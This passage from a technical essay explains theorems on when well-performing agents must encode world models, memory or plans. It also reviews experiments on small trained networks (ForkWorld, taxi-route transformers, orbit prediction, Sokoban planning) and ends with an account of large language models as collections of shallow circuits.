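Variety can also come from changes to the environment while the goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt's causal theorem relies on this kind of variety, but it covers only decisions that do not affect the variables that determine the agent's utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in an industrial plant that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. They also apply it to tasks with a sequence of decisions and hidden states.

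Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and to work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. This extends the theory to more kinds of task, but their algorithm for extracting the model relies on an optimal policy oracle, which returns the best policy for each changed environment. A trained network can only approximate such an oracle.

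Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a lamp in the lobby always lights up when the lift comes. To plan in this building, the robot only needs to know that the two happen together, not whether the lift switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit calls the lift. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the robot must know which causes which to predict whether the lift will still come. A network trained in a single unchanging building may never need this causal knowledge, however many goals it has. Having only one goal does not by itself make training narrow, because a network may still need causal knowledge if its surroundings change in enough ways.

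### What ordinary tasks test

The diagnostic goals are artificial. Few training sets would reward a robot for turning left, then pressing a button 25 times and having the lift come at most 12 times. A network that has never been trained on such a goal could fail at it because it cannot interpret the instruction, even if it has learned accurately how often the lift comes. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, including tasks outside their formal language, but they leave identifying them to future work.

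An observer can also estimate probabilities in an agent's environment from its choices in some ordinary tasks. Suppose a robot has to deliver parcels upstairs before a deadline. It can wait for the lift, which comes with probability P each minute, or take the stairs, where it arrives in time with probability 0.8 whatever the deadline. With a deadline of T minutes, waiting for the lift succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^T. If a perfect robot takes the stairs when it has three minutes and the lift when it has four, an observer who knows how reliable the stairs are can infer that P is between 0.33 and 0.42. If the robot has a failure rate of up to 0.1, the range widens to between 0.27 and 0.52.

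If every delivery has a deadline of ten minutes, the range is much wider. If a perfect robot takes the lift, we learn only that P is at least 0.15. The robot would behave the same way if the lift came every minute, so it doesn't need to distinguish the two cases. Nayebi concludes more generally that "necessity is task-relative", because no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish things its goals never test.

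For a network trained on one narrow job, the theorems can therefore show at most that it models the parts of the environment that affect its choices, and only as precisely as those choices require. The delivery robot with ten minutes for every parcel may know exactly how often the lift comes, but its success is evidence only that it knows the lift is more likely than the stairs to get a parcel there in time.

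## What the bounds say about internal state

The delivery robot's record shows that it has some information about the lift, but not whether it contains a model or plans with one. A theorem could establish that an observer can calculate a world model from the policy's responses, that the policy's memory must distinguish certain histories, or that the system plans with a model towards outcomes it represents as valuable. Only the last amounts to full agent structure. The bounds for fully visible environments address the first. Newer bounds for environments with hidden states also constrain memory, but no bound yet covers planning.

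### A model calculated from answers

Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model. They do not prove that the agent uses this model for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They argue that if an algorithm can turn a policy into transition probabilities, the policy must contain the information in those probabilities.

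The 13-kilobyte table of answers to the diagnostic goals meets this condition, although every entry is just "left" or "right". A trained network must hold the same information somewhere in its weights, but the information could be as scattered there as it is in the table. Levine has the same reservation about the earlier theorem on causal models, which does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

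Interpretability researchers often look inside the network by training a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from the network's activations (the values it computes as it runs). Richens and colleagues point out that their method needs no access to activations and works for every agent that meets their assumptions, whereas researchers may have to retrain a probe for each network. Even when a probe succeeds, it can still be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. But a probe may find knowledge in a network that plans too badly for the theorem to apply.

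The theorem also concerns the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs. Suppose the lift comes half the time but the robot acts as if it came 70 per cent of the time. Its regret on some diagnostic goals will be high, so the guarantee will be weak or absent. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers the robot's 70 per cent, with the same error bound. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, which is what a sceptic doubts.

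### When memory must keep two histories apart

An agent that can see everything relevant needs little memory, but it needs more when some of the relevant facts are hidden. Suppose a robot has spent the morning pressing the lift button in one of two buildings with identical lobbies. The lift comes 75 per cent of the time in one building and 25 per cent in the other. Because the robot's current observation would be the same in both, it can only use its memory of earlier presses to predict whether the lift is likely to come next time.

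Nayebi proves a bound on aliasing, which means storing two different histories as the same memory state. If the robot's memory is the same in both buildings, it bets on the lift with the same probability q in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the good building and q in the bad one, so its average error probability is ½ for any q. A wrong bet at margin γ has a relative regret of c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), so the average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2, which is one third at a margin of 0.25.

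Now take many pairs of histories with the same last observation, and many tests. Each test is a sequence of actions and a bet on what the agent will observe. Let A be the share of these combinations in which the memory is the same but the right bets are opposite, each by a margin of at least γ. Then

A ≤ 2δ̄/c(γ),

where δ̄ is the average regret over the pairs and tests. At an average regret of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, A is at most 0.15. A better proof could not lower this figure, because a robot that confuses exactly 15 per cent of the combinations, all at a margin of 0.25, and bets perfectly otherwise has an average regret of exactly 0.05.

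The bound tightens in proportion as regret falls, so the result is stable, but whether it is informative depends on the tests. If every combination calls for opposite bets at a margin of 0.25, a robot without memory has an average regret of one third, and a regret of 0.05 shows that the robot's memory keeps at least 85 per cent of the combinations apart. If only a tenth of the combinations call for clearly opposite bets, a robot without memory could have an average regret of 0.033, so a regret of 0.05 would not show that a robot has any memory.

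Memory here means any summary of the history through which the policy acts. A recurrent network's memory is the fixed-length list of numbers it carries from each step to the next. A language model can look back over all the text in its context, so the text itself can count as its memory. Different texts are then always different memory states, so the theorem holds trivially and implies nothing about what the network computes from the text.

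### Recovering predictions about hidden facts

Distinguishing two histories takes only one bit, much less than knowing the probability of a hidden fact. Simple bets can't generally reveal that probability. In Nayebi's example, the hidden fact is settled at the start, like whether a lift will work all day or be broken all day. If the chance that it works is above one half, the best bet on every possible test is the same whether that chance is 0.51 or 0.99.

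The robot's choices between the event and lotteries with known odds do reveal it approximately. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the estimated probability of the event is the fraction of lotteries that the robot rejects in favour of the event, or the average probability of rejecting them if it chooses at random. The mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

The first term comes from the area of a triangle. Suppose the event has probability p but the robot keeps choosing it until the lottery's odds reach p + x. For each lottery with odds λ between p and p + x, this choice lowers the robot's chance of winning by λ − p. Plotted against λ, these losses form a triangle with area x²/2, so x² is at most twice the average regret. The other term comes from the spacing of the lotteries. With one lottery, at odds of one half, this term is 0.25, the largest squared error that an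 uninformed guess of 0.5 can have.

The table gives both of Nayebi's bounds at several levels of average regret. The last column is the root mean squared error with ten lotteries.

| Average regret | Share aliased, margin 0.1 | Share aliased, margin 0.25 | Typical error in recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
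| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | empty | 0.60 | empty |

The bound on recovered probabilities is the more demanding of the two. Halving the error requires cutting regret to a quarter, and extra lotteries help little once regret is the main source of error. The bound is uninformative once average regret reaches about 0.12. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a blind guess of 0.5 has a typical error of 0.29, so the bound is no better than guessing at a regret of about 0.04. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 may therefore have to distinguish most of the tested histories, even though the bound gives no useful information about the probabilities it assigns.

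When the bound is informative, it constrains the agent's internal state. All the robot's answers at a given moment depend on its history only through its memory, so the memory must contain enough information to calculate the predictions. These predictions are only about observations. If a worn cable and a careless porter would make the lift fail equally often and in the same pattern, no bet on observations could show which cause the robot represents internally.

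For environments in which a fixed set of predictions determines all the others by linear rules, Nayebi shows that an observer can also recover the rules by which the predictions change after each action and observation. This is closer to a working world model, but the proof works only when average regret is very low. With two basic predictions, two actions and two observations, it must be below about 0.6 per cent even in the most favourable case.

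### Hidden environments that demand different actions

The bets in Nayebi's theorems are artificial, like the diagnostic goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar result from ordinary actions. The agent acts in one of several environments without being told which, and pursues a goal that yields utility, discounted by a factor β at each step.

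Suppose two buildings share a lobby from which the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. In each building the robot reaches the lobby with probability at least ρ, at step t, and going the wrong way costs at least a value gap g. If the robot goes the wrong way with probability w once it is there, it loses at least ρ × βᵗ × g × w. So if its total shortfall in expected utility is at most ε, w is at most

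η = ε/(ρ × βᵗ × g).

The quantity for the other building, η′, may differ because the robot may reach the lobby at a different step. The robot therefore turns left with probability at least 1 − η in one building and at most η′ in the other. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so its memory must differ between the buildings at least as much as its choices do. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states is therefore at least 1 − η − η′. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

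If the reach probability is 0.9, the discounting is 0.9 (about ten steps at β = 0.99), the value gap is 0.5 and the shortfall is 0.05, then η is 0.05/0.405, or about 0.12. If η′ is the same, the distance is at least 0.75, so someone who could read the memory could name the building correctly at least 88 per cent of the time, starting from even odds. The guarantee weakens steadily as the shortfall grows and disappears at a shortfall of about 0.2. Discounting can also remove it, because a mistake made late enough hardly affects the total. If the robot reaches the lobby after 100 steps instead of ten, the minimum distance falls to 0.39, and at about 150 steps it is 0.

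The theorem assumes a small shortfall for every goal in every environment, but the proof uses only one goal and the two environments it compares. A network that fails on other goals or in other environments can still meet the condition the proof needs.

The harder condition is that the shortfall compares the robot with the best policy for each building, in effect a policy that is told which building it is in. A robot with no evidence about the building before it reaches the lobby has the same distribution of memories in both buildings, so it must fall short by 0.2 or more in at least one of them. If it has to try one direction to find out, the wasted steps add to the shortfall. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) works out when the states compatible with one history have no best action in common, and how much regret is then unavoidable. Nayebi's regret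 doesn't include this shortfall, because it compares the robot with the best bet given the same history, so any bet has zero regret when the evidence favours neither answer.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can decode approximate transition probabilities from memory, and they test this result alongside the first in a small grid world. The theorem assumes that the memory already contains enough to predict the value of every action for a set of probe goals. Each of these values is an expectation about the next state, so a memory that contains enough to predict them all contains the transition probabilities almost by definition. The theorem doesn't derive this assumption from good performance, so it doesn't show that success on the agent's main goals would produce such a memory.

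### An agent that observes nothing

Cifuentes extends the error bound for random policies, unchanged, to environments with hidden states. The bound holds even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent can't tell states apart by observing them. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive, because the theorem seems to imply that an agent can know an environment it has never seen.

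The diagnostic goals explain this. After the opening turn, a blindfolded robot can move and press buttons at random. Because every state is reachable from every other, it will eventually press the lobby button N times. The lift comes with probability P at each press whether or not the robot can see it, so the blindfolded robot has the same chance of success as a sighted one. The only decision that matters is the opening turn, and the robot has to know P to make it correctly.

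This is possible because the goals refer to the real state of the environment, so the robot can succeed without ever finding out that it has, and because there is no penalty for time. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false with such a penalty. If the goals referred to observations instead, a blindfolded robot's success would not depend on P, and it could be optimal while knowing nothing about P. It is an open question which probabilities an observer could recover when the agent sees only part of its environment and has goals about observations.

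A trained network could have goals about states it does not observe, because a simulator can calculate reward from the true state of the environment while the network receives only camera images. Through that reward, the network's weights could come to reflect the transition probabilities P. But the blindfolded robot's policy determines P without any internal record of the current state, since the robot cannot tell where it is and needs no memory of what has happened. Conversely, the robot in the two lobbies needs a memory that distinguishes the buildings, though that memory may contain no transition probabilities.

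### What a memory is a model of

A robot that turns the correct way in both buildings might have stored "the lift is on the left" or "turn left at the lobby". Either would satisfy the theorem about the two buildings, but the second describes the robot's own future action.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this distinction. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts what happens when the two interact. A state sufficient for one of these predictions may be insufficient for another.

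In the main example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment contains one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action. A model that predicts the readings after any possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because long runs without a reset can produce infinitely many degrees of confidence about the bit. But the agent has only three memory states and never goes more than two steps without a reset, so only finitely many degrees of confidence arise, and a finite model can predict the readings in its runs. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact state learned from an agent's own runs need not represent the full environment. A network with such a state could predict badly once it was made to act differently.

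Varied tests make it less likely that an agent's memory holds only instructions for how to respond. In Nayebi's setting, the same memory state has to serve for every test that might follow, so it must contain either the relevant facts or a separate instruction for each test. When there are many tests, the facts usually take less memory to store, but the theorem allows both.

### Planning, values and modules

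A planner and a table of all the planner's answers have the same policy. The recovery and memory theorems make assumptions only about how well the policy performs, so they apply equally to both, and tighter bounds would not change this. A proof that a network plans would need another premise, such as one about the network's size or how much it computes before acting.

The theorem leaves out a network's values for a different reason. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which infers a world model from a policy and a goal, with two older problems. Planning produces a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. In their method the observer supplies the diagnostic goals, so the theorem implies nothing about what a network pursues when nobody has given it a goal.

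Levine notes that without further assumptions, we cannot infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, even in principle, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot takes the stairs rather than the lift, and the stairs get it there in time with probability 0.8. It may value both routes equally and believe that the lift would succeed with probability 0.5. Or it may believe that the lift would succeed with probability 0.9 but value arriving by lift only 0.8 times as much, which makes the lift worth 0.72 and the stairs 0.8. The difference matters for AI safety because the second robot would still avoid a lift it knew to be reliable.

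Nayebi's "informational modularity" result proves a limit on aliasing within each block of tests. If a block makes up a share p of all tests, its limit is the overall limit divided by p. At an average regret of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, the limit is 0.30 for a block with half the tests, and it rules nothing out for any block with 15 per cent of them or fewer. A single undivided list of numbers can satisfy the limit for every block, so the theorem doesn't require a network to have separate parts for separate kinds of task, although its name may suggest that it does. It therefore doesn't require a module in the usual interpretability sense, which is a component that researchers can locate and disable without much effect on other tasks.

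A related result shows that memory must track conditions that persist over time and reverse the right answer to a test. Nayebi compares such variables to functional ingredients of emotion, but the proof shows only that memory must track them. Nayebi also shows that two agents must have the same memory states up to relabelling, but only in the limit of zero regret and if neither stores more than it needs. No error bound covers agents that miss either condition.

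### Recovery from limited queries

Even recovering a model from answers is incomplete as a practical method. Richens and Everitt's causal theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. Levine's open problem, from a September 2026 list for mathematicians, instead assumes that each experiment reveals one sampled action. The environment has finitely many yes-or-no variables, the utility is known, and the theorem's limit on regret still applies. The problem is to prove how many experiments it takes to determine the causal links and to estimate the probabilities to a chosen accuracy, and how that number depends on the regret limit.

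More experiments cannot remove the error that regret allows, because a doctor with some regret may switch drugs slightly too early every time. Levine therefore suggests starting with two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour, and then measuring how much uncertainty sampling adds.

Sampling adds little error for Nayebi's lotteries. If the observer sees one sampled answer for each of K lotteries and can return the agent to the same memory state before each question, the mean squared error grows by at most 1/(4K). With 100 lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is still at most about 0.15. The causal procedure is more sensitive to sampling, because errors can accumulate from one variable to the next.

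Levine describes interventions on an agent's inputs or activations as further, harder problems. A planner would differ from a table of its answers in its activations, because the planner has to compute something about the future before it acts, while using the table only requires looking up the right row.

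## Experiments on small trained agents

In a small artificial environment, researchers know every transition probability, so they can check a model recovered from the agent against the truth. They can also look for signs of planning inside the agent. The models recovered in such experiments range from nearly complete maps to nonsensical laws of gravity.

### Recovering a transition table from a planner

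Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents at each of several walk lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, with actions chosen at random. The observer then gave each agent goals of depth 10 to 600 that required choosing between a run of successes and a run of failures. Cifuentes also analysed this type of goal.

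The agent was a planner with an explicit model. It estimated the transition probabilities from its walk and, for each goal, computed the best policy under those estimates. The experiment therefore tests whether an observer who sees only the agent's choices can recover a model the agent is known to have. It can't show whether a network trained without a model would acquire one.

The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

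| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Whether these errors are small depends on which transitions the average covers. Richens and colleagues describe an average over all combinations of state, action and next state. With that average, guessing a probability of 0 for every transition would give an error of 0.05, and the recovered models would have a lower error only after 4,000 or 5,000 steps of experience.

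The figures fit better if the average covers only the transitions that can happen, for which guessing 0 gives an error of at least 0.2. In a walk of 10,000 steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action comes up about 100 times. In a walk of 500 steps, each comes up about five times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes gives an average error of about 0.03 with 100 tries and 0.13 with five. The measured errors at large depth are 0.031 and 0.155, respectively. Including the impossible transitions, which counting always gets right, would make the expected errors about four times smaller. On this reading, even the worst figure in the results table beats guessing 0, and at large depth the method recovers the agent's own table, including its mistakes, with little added error.

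Richens and colleagues report that the average error falls roughly as 1/√n, like the worst-case bound. Here n is the greatest depth at which an agent keeps its average regret to 0.04, and agents with more experience reach greater depths. With experience fixed at 10,000 steps, the error falls from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.032 at 100, then barely changes, reaching 0.031 at 600. Deeper goals measure the agent's estimates more precisely but don't correct them, so the 1/√n trend comes largely from the extra experience.

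Every agent failed completely at some goals. Even an agent with a good table can do this badly when a goal involves long runs. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent estimates it at 0.48. If the agent must bet on either 100 successes in a row or 110 failures in a row, it chooses the failures, because 0.52¹¹⁰ is larger than 0.48¹⁰⁰. The true chance of 110 failures is about a thousand times smaller than that of 100 successes, so the agent's failure rate on this goal is 99.9 per cent, although its estimate is wrong by only 0.02. Estimation errors do less harm in bets on "at most k" successes.

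### Memory at a fork

Yamin and colleagues trained neural networks in ForkWorld, a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other going down. The network receives its position and the end it has to reach. In half the episodes the up and down buttons are swapped, and the network can find out whether they are only by pressing one.

Yamin and colleagues trained four networks for 5,000 episodes each, and repeated this eight times from different starting weights. One network received only the current observation. Another received the last three observations and the two actions between them. The other two were recurrent, and one of these also received its previous action.

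The network without memory succeeded in 19 per cent of test episodes, the one with three observations in 88 per cent, and the recurrent ones in 75 and 78 per cent. A policy without memory can succeed half the time by always pressing the same vertical button, so the 19 per cent figure reflects unstable training as well as missing memory. Yamin and colleagues found that the network without memory often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent networks' failures are not all due to missing information either, since even with an input showing whether the buttons were swapped, a recurrent network succeeded only 78 per cent of the time.

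Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe to tell from a network's activations at the fork whether the buttons were swapped. On the first arrival, the probe was right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. On later visits, after the network had tried an arm and come back, accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent for the networks with memory and 50 per cent for the one without. The high accuracy is unsurprising for the network with three observations, because its input still includes the button it pressed and where that led, but the recurrent networks had to carry that information forward.

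None of these networks met the condition of the theorem that the experiment illustrates. The theorem compares an agent with a policy that knows about the buttons from the start. Such a policy would lose only about 0.02 in value by wasting a step at the fork, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds once an agent falls short of the policy by half that amount, about 0.01. An agent that has to learn about the buttons by trying them loses about 0.04 when its first press is wrong. In at least one version of the maze, its first press is wrong at least half the time, so it loses at least 0.02 on average. So no agent without the label can meet the condition in ForkWorld.

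The theorem also concerns the first arrival, when the probe detected nothing. The networks do show clear separation on later visits, but the theorem does not predict it. Nayebi's bound on aliasing fits this result better, because its regret excludes losses incurred while gathering information.

Yamin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next position from an agent's memory and chosen action. At the fork, its error rate was 17 and 28 per cent for the recurrent networks and 33 per cent for the network with three observations. Always predicting the most common next position gave an error rate of 46 to 48 per cent for these agents. For the network without memory, both methods had an error rate of 28 per cent.

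These error rates are poor measures of how much each memory contains. Suppose an ideal agent guesses at the fork and comes back once if it was wrong. In 200 episodes it makes 200 first visits, when its memory can't be used to predict which way it will move, and about 100 return visits, when it can. The prediction is then wrong in about 100 of 300 cases, or 33 per cent, the same rate as for the network with three observations. The recurrent networks' lower error rates are probably due to more moves at the fork with predictable results, such as extra returns, rather than better models.

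### Street maps

Much larger networks can be nearly perfect at their task and still appear to have no coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. Some networks trained on shortest paths, some on shortest paths calculated with slightly altered distances, and some on random walks.

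Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. But legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, much as the robot that always turns left wins most of its bets.

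A stricter test by Vafa and colleagues takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. A network with a perfect map would score 1. The network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, the one trained on altered distances scored 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes every time with 10 per cent of its turns replaced, and 74 per cent of the time with three quarters replaced. Even so, a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible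 directions and flyovers, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

That conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could reliably identify the taxi's current position from the network's activations at 99.6 per cent of intersections. For 89 per cent of the legal moves they tested, they could also identify the next intersection. The network uses this information. When they altered the activations to encode a different intersection, the network's next turn was usually correct for the new position at 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

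The routes still go wrong because the network misidentifies the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it. This is most likely when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such cases made up only 0.1 per cent of positions in training, but 5.4 per cent in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on the test of continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

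Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a good model in an agent like this one. Behavioural tests can also miss one. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 of the paired routes. In every pair, the activations correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes, although 94 pairs failed the test of continuations.

The pessimistic conclusion holds for the networks trained on less varied routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1 per cent in the one with altered distances. The variety of routes may explain the difference, but the random-walk network also trained on far more data, 4.7 billion tokens (here mostly single turns) compared with 120 million and 1.7 billion for the other two. Network size is a less likely explanation, because a narrower network trained on random walks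 did as well as the large one, with 99.7 per cent of intersections identified.

### Orbits and board games

A network may learn to predict something without learning the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict gravitational force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one formula depended on a single mass and not on distance.

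These results are evidence against easy transfer to new tasks, but they do not contradict the theorems. In the theorems, a world model is something that predicts the next state, and this network already predicted the next position. Its task did not require it to predict forces. An astronomer can predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, without knowing what force keeps the planet on it.

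The same study found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the whole board. The board it produced was often wrong but had exactly the same legal next moves as the true board. Two boards with the same legal moves are hard to tell apart when the task is predicting moves. This fits Nayebi's point that an agent need only distinguish what its goals test, although two such boards can lead to different legal moves later in the game.

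The network's trouble with orbits came partly from how it received the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note in *From Kepler to Newton* that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear fit from its representations of the bins to the true coordinates explained only 86 per cent of the variation. Without a reliable measure of distance, a network can't calculate a force that depends on it.

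Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. On a simpler set of orbits, with one planet around a fixed sun, their networks learned to fit ellipses. When a network could use only the most recent positions, it couldn't fit an ellipse to a long history, and it learned to represent force. Both versions predict orbits, so good predictions alone aren't enough to tell which model a network has learned.

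### Planning in Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network trained on 250 million moves, on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The training was model-free, meaning it rewarded success without giving the network a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead.

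Bush and colleagues say an agent is planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

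The network performs three rounds of computation before each move. When Bush and colleagues made it wait for five moves at the start of a level, the routes represented in its activations predicted its later behavior more accurately. A lookup table that produced the same moves would not improve by waiting. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the network's internal computation, which theorems about policies leave out.

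Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes affect behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, and altering the activations to represent the long one. The network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when the change concerned the player's path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it concerned a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the player's path and 4 to 32 per cent for a box's path.

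In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced part of the procedure in the weights of another network with the same design. For each square, the network stores values that represent future moves in a given direction. Its weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. They also extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

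Erasing the information that 59 route-representing groups of these stored values carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 groups that did not represent routes cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen route groups. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same structures in four other networks trained separately.

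These networks come close to having all three parts of agent structure: a partial transition model, a search process, and a representation of the targets from which the search starts. They do not have the separate components that Wentworth hoped to prove necessary. The same weights encode the effects of a move and extend the plan, so modelling and planning are mixed together, somewhat as in Flint's agent.

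The network's design also helped, because it keeps a separate set of values for each square and repeats the same local calculation across the board. This suits a search that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

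### Breadth, length and accuracy compared

The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Variety in training | Length of tasks | Performance | Structure recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner in a random environment | random actions in every state | goal depth up to 600 | fails some goals completely | transition table, with average error down to 0.03 |
| ForkWorld, networks with memory | two goals, two versions of the buttons | up to 50 steps | 75 to 88 per cent success | one hidden fact, after one try |
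| Taxi, shortest paths | efficient routes only | under 100 turns | 97 per cent of routes are shortest | 13 per cent of intersections |
| Taxi, random walks | wandering routes | under 100 turns | nearly all turns legal | over 99 per cent of intersections, 89 per cent of tested moves |
| Orbits | many solar systems, one type of question | 1,000 observations | over 99.99 per cent of variation explained | no consistent law of force |
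| Sokoban | many different levels | plans reach more than ten moves ahead | among the best model-free results | plans and part of a transition model |

Accuracy on the training task poorly predicts how much structure researchers can recover from a network. The orbit network and the shortest-path network were both excellent at their training tasks, but researchers recovered little structure from either. They easily recovered the planner's table, even though the planner failed completely at some goals.

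The variety of the training routes explains the difference between the taxi networks better than their length does. A network trained on efficient routes rarely has to continue from an unusual position, while one trained on random walks has to predict legal turns after almost any sequence of moves. Routes averaged about 41 tokens for shortest paths, 52 for random walks and 55 for routes with altered distances, yet the network trained on altered distances learned almost as poor a map as the one trained on shortest paths. The random-walk network also had more training data, which may have contributed, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of variety.

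The kind of variety matters too. The orbit network trained on millions of different solar systems, but its task was always to predict the next position. Sokoban levels differ in which pushes are safe, and a mistake may become visible only many moves later. A fixed rule of thumb fails on many such levels, so looking ahead helps. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways, including the design of the networks and the methods used to examine them.

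None of these experiments directly tests an error bound on a trained network. Richens and colleagues measured regret and recovered probabilities, but from an agent with a built-in model. The other groups trained networks without giving them diagnostic goals, so the networks' regret on those goals is unknown. Researchers could test a bound directly by training a network without a built-in model in an environment with known probabilities, measuring its regret on the diagnostic goals, and comparing the recovered model's error with the bound. A simulator could easily handle an environment with 20 states and five actions.

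## Observations of large language models

Large language models come much closer than small maze-solving networks to the breadth that the theorems assume. They train on text on almost every subject people write about, and many then train further with rewards on tasks such as programming. Their competence is still uneven, and researchers disagree about whether it comes from anything like agent structure.

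### A table of shallow circuits

The proponent of one account in the forum discussions would have expected, in 2019, that systems as capable as the language models of early 2026 would be relentless optimisers, pursuing their goals by every available route, but they mostly aren't. The proposed explanation is that a language model is a vast collection of shallow circuits, each of which turns one kind of input into one kind of output. The circuits overlap in the same activations, so a network can hold far more of them than its width suggests. The output of one circuit can also serve as the input of another. Such a collection of special-purpose rules can fit in a network that is too small to be a complete table.

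The circuits are shallow because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one in a fixed number of layers, around 100 in a large model. A general-purpose search needs many steps in sequence, because each predicted outcome is the starting point for the next prediction. On this account, the network has too few layers for such a search, so it picks a strategy based on features of the problem that it can compute quickly and in parallel.

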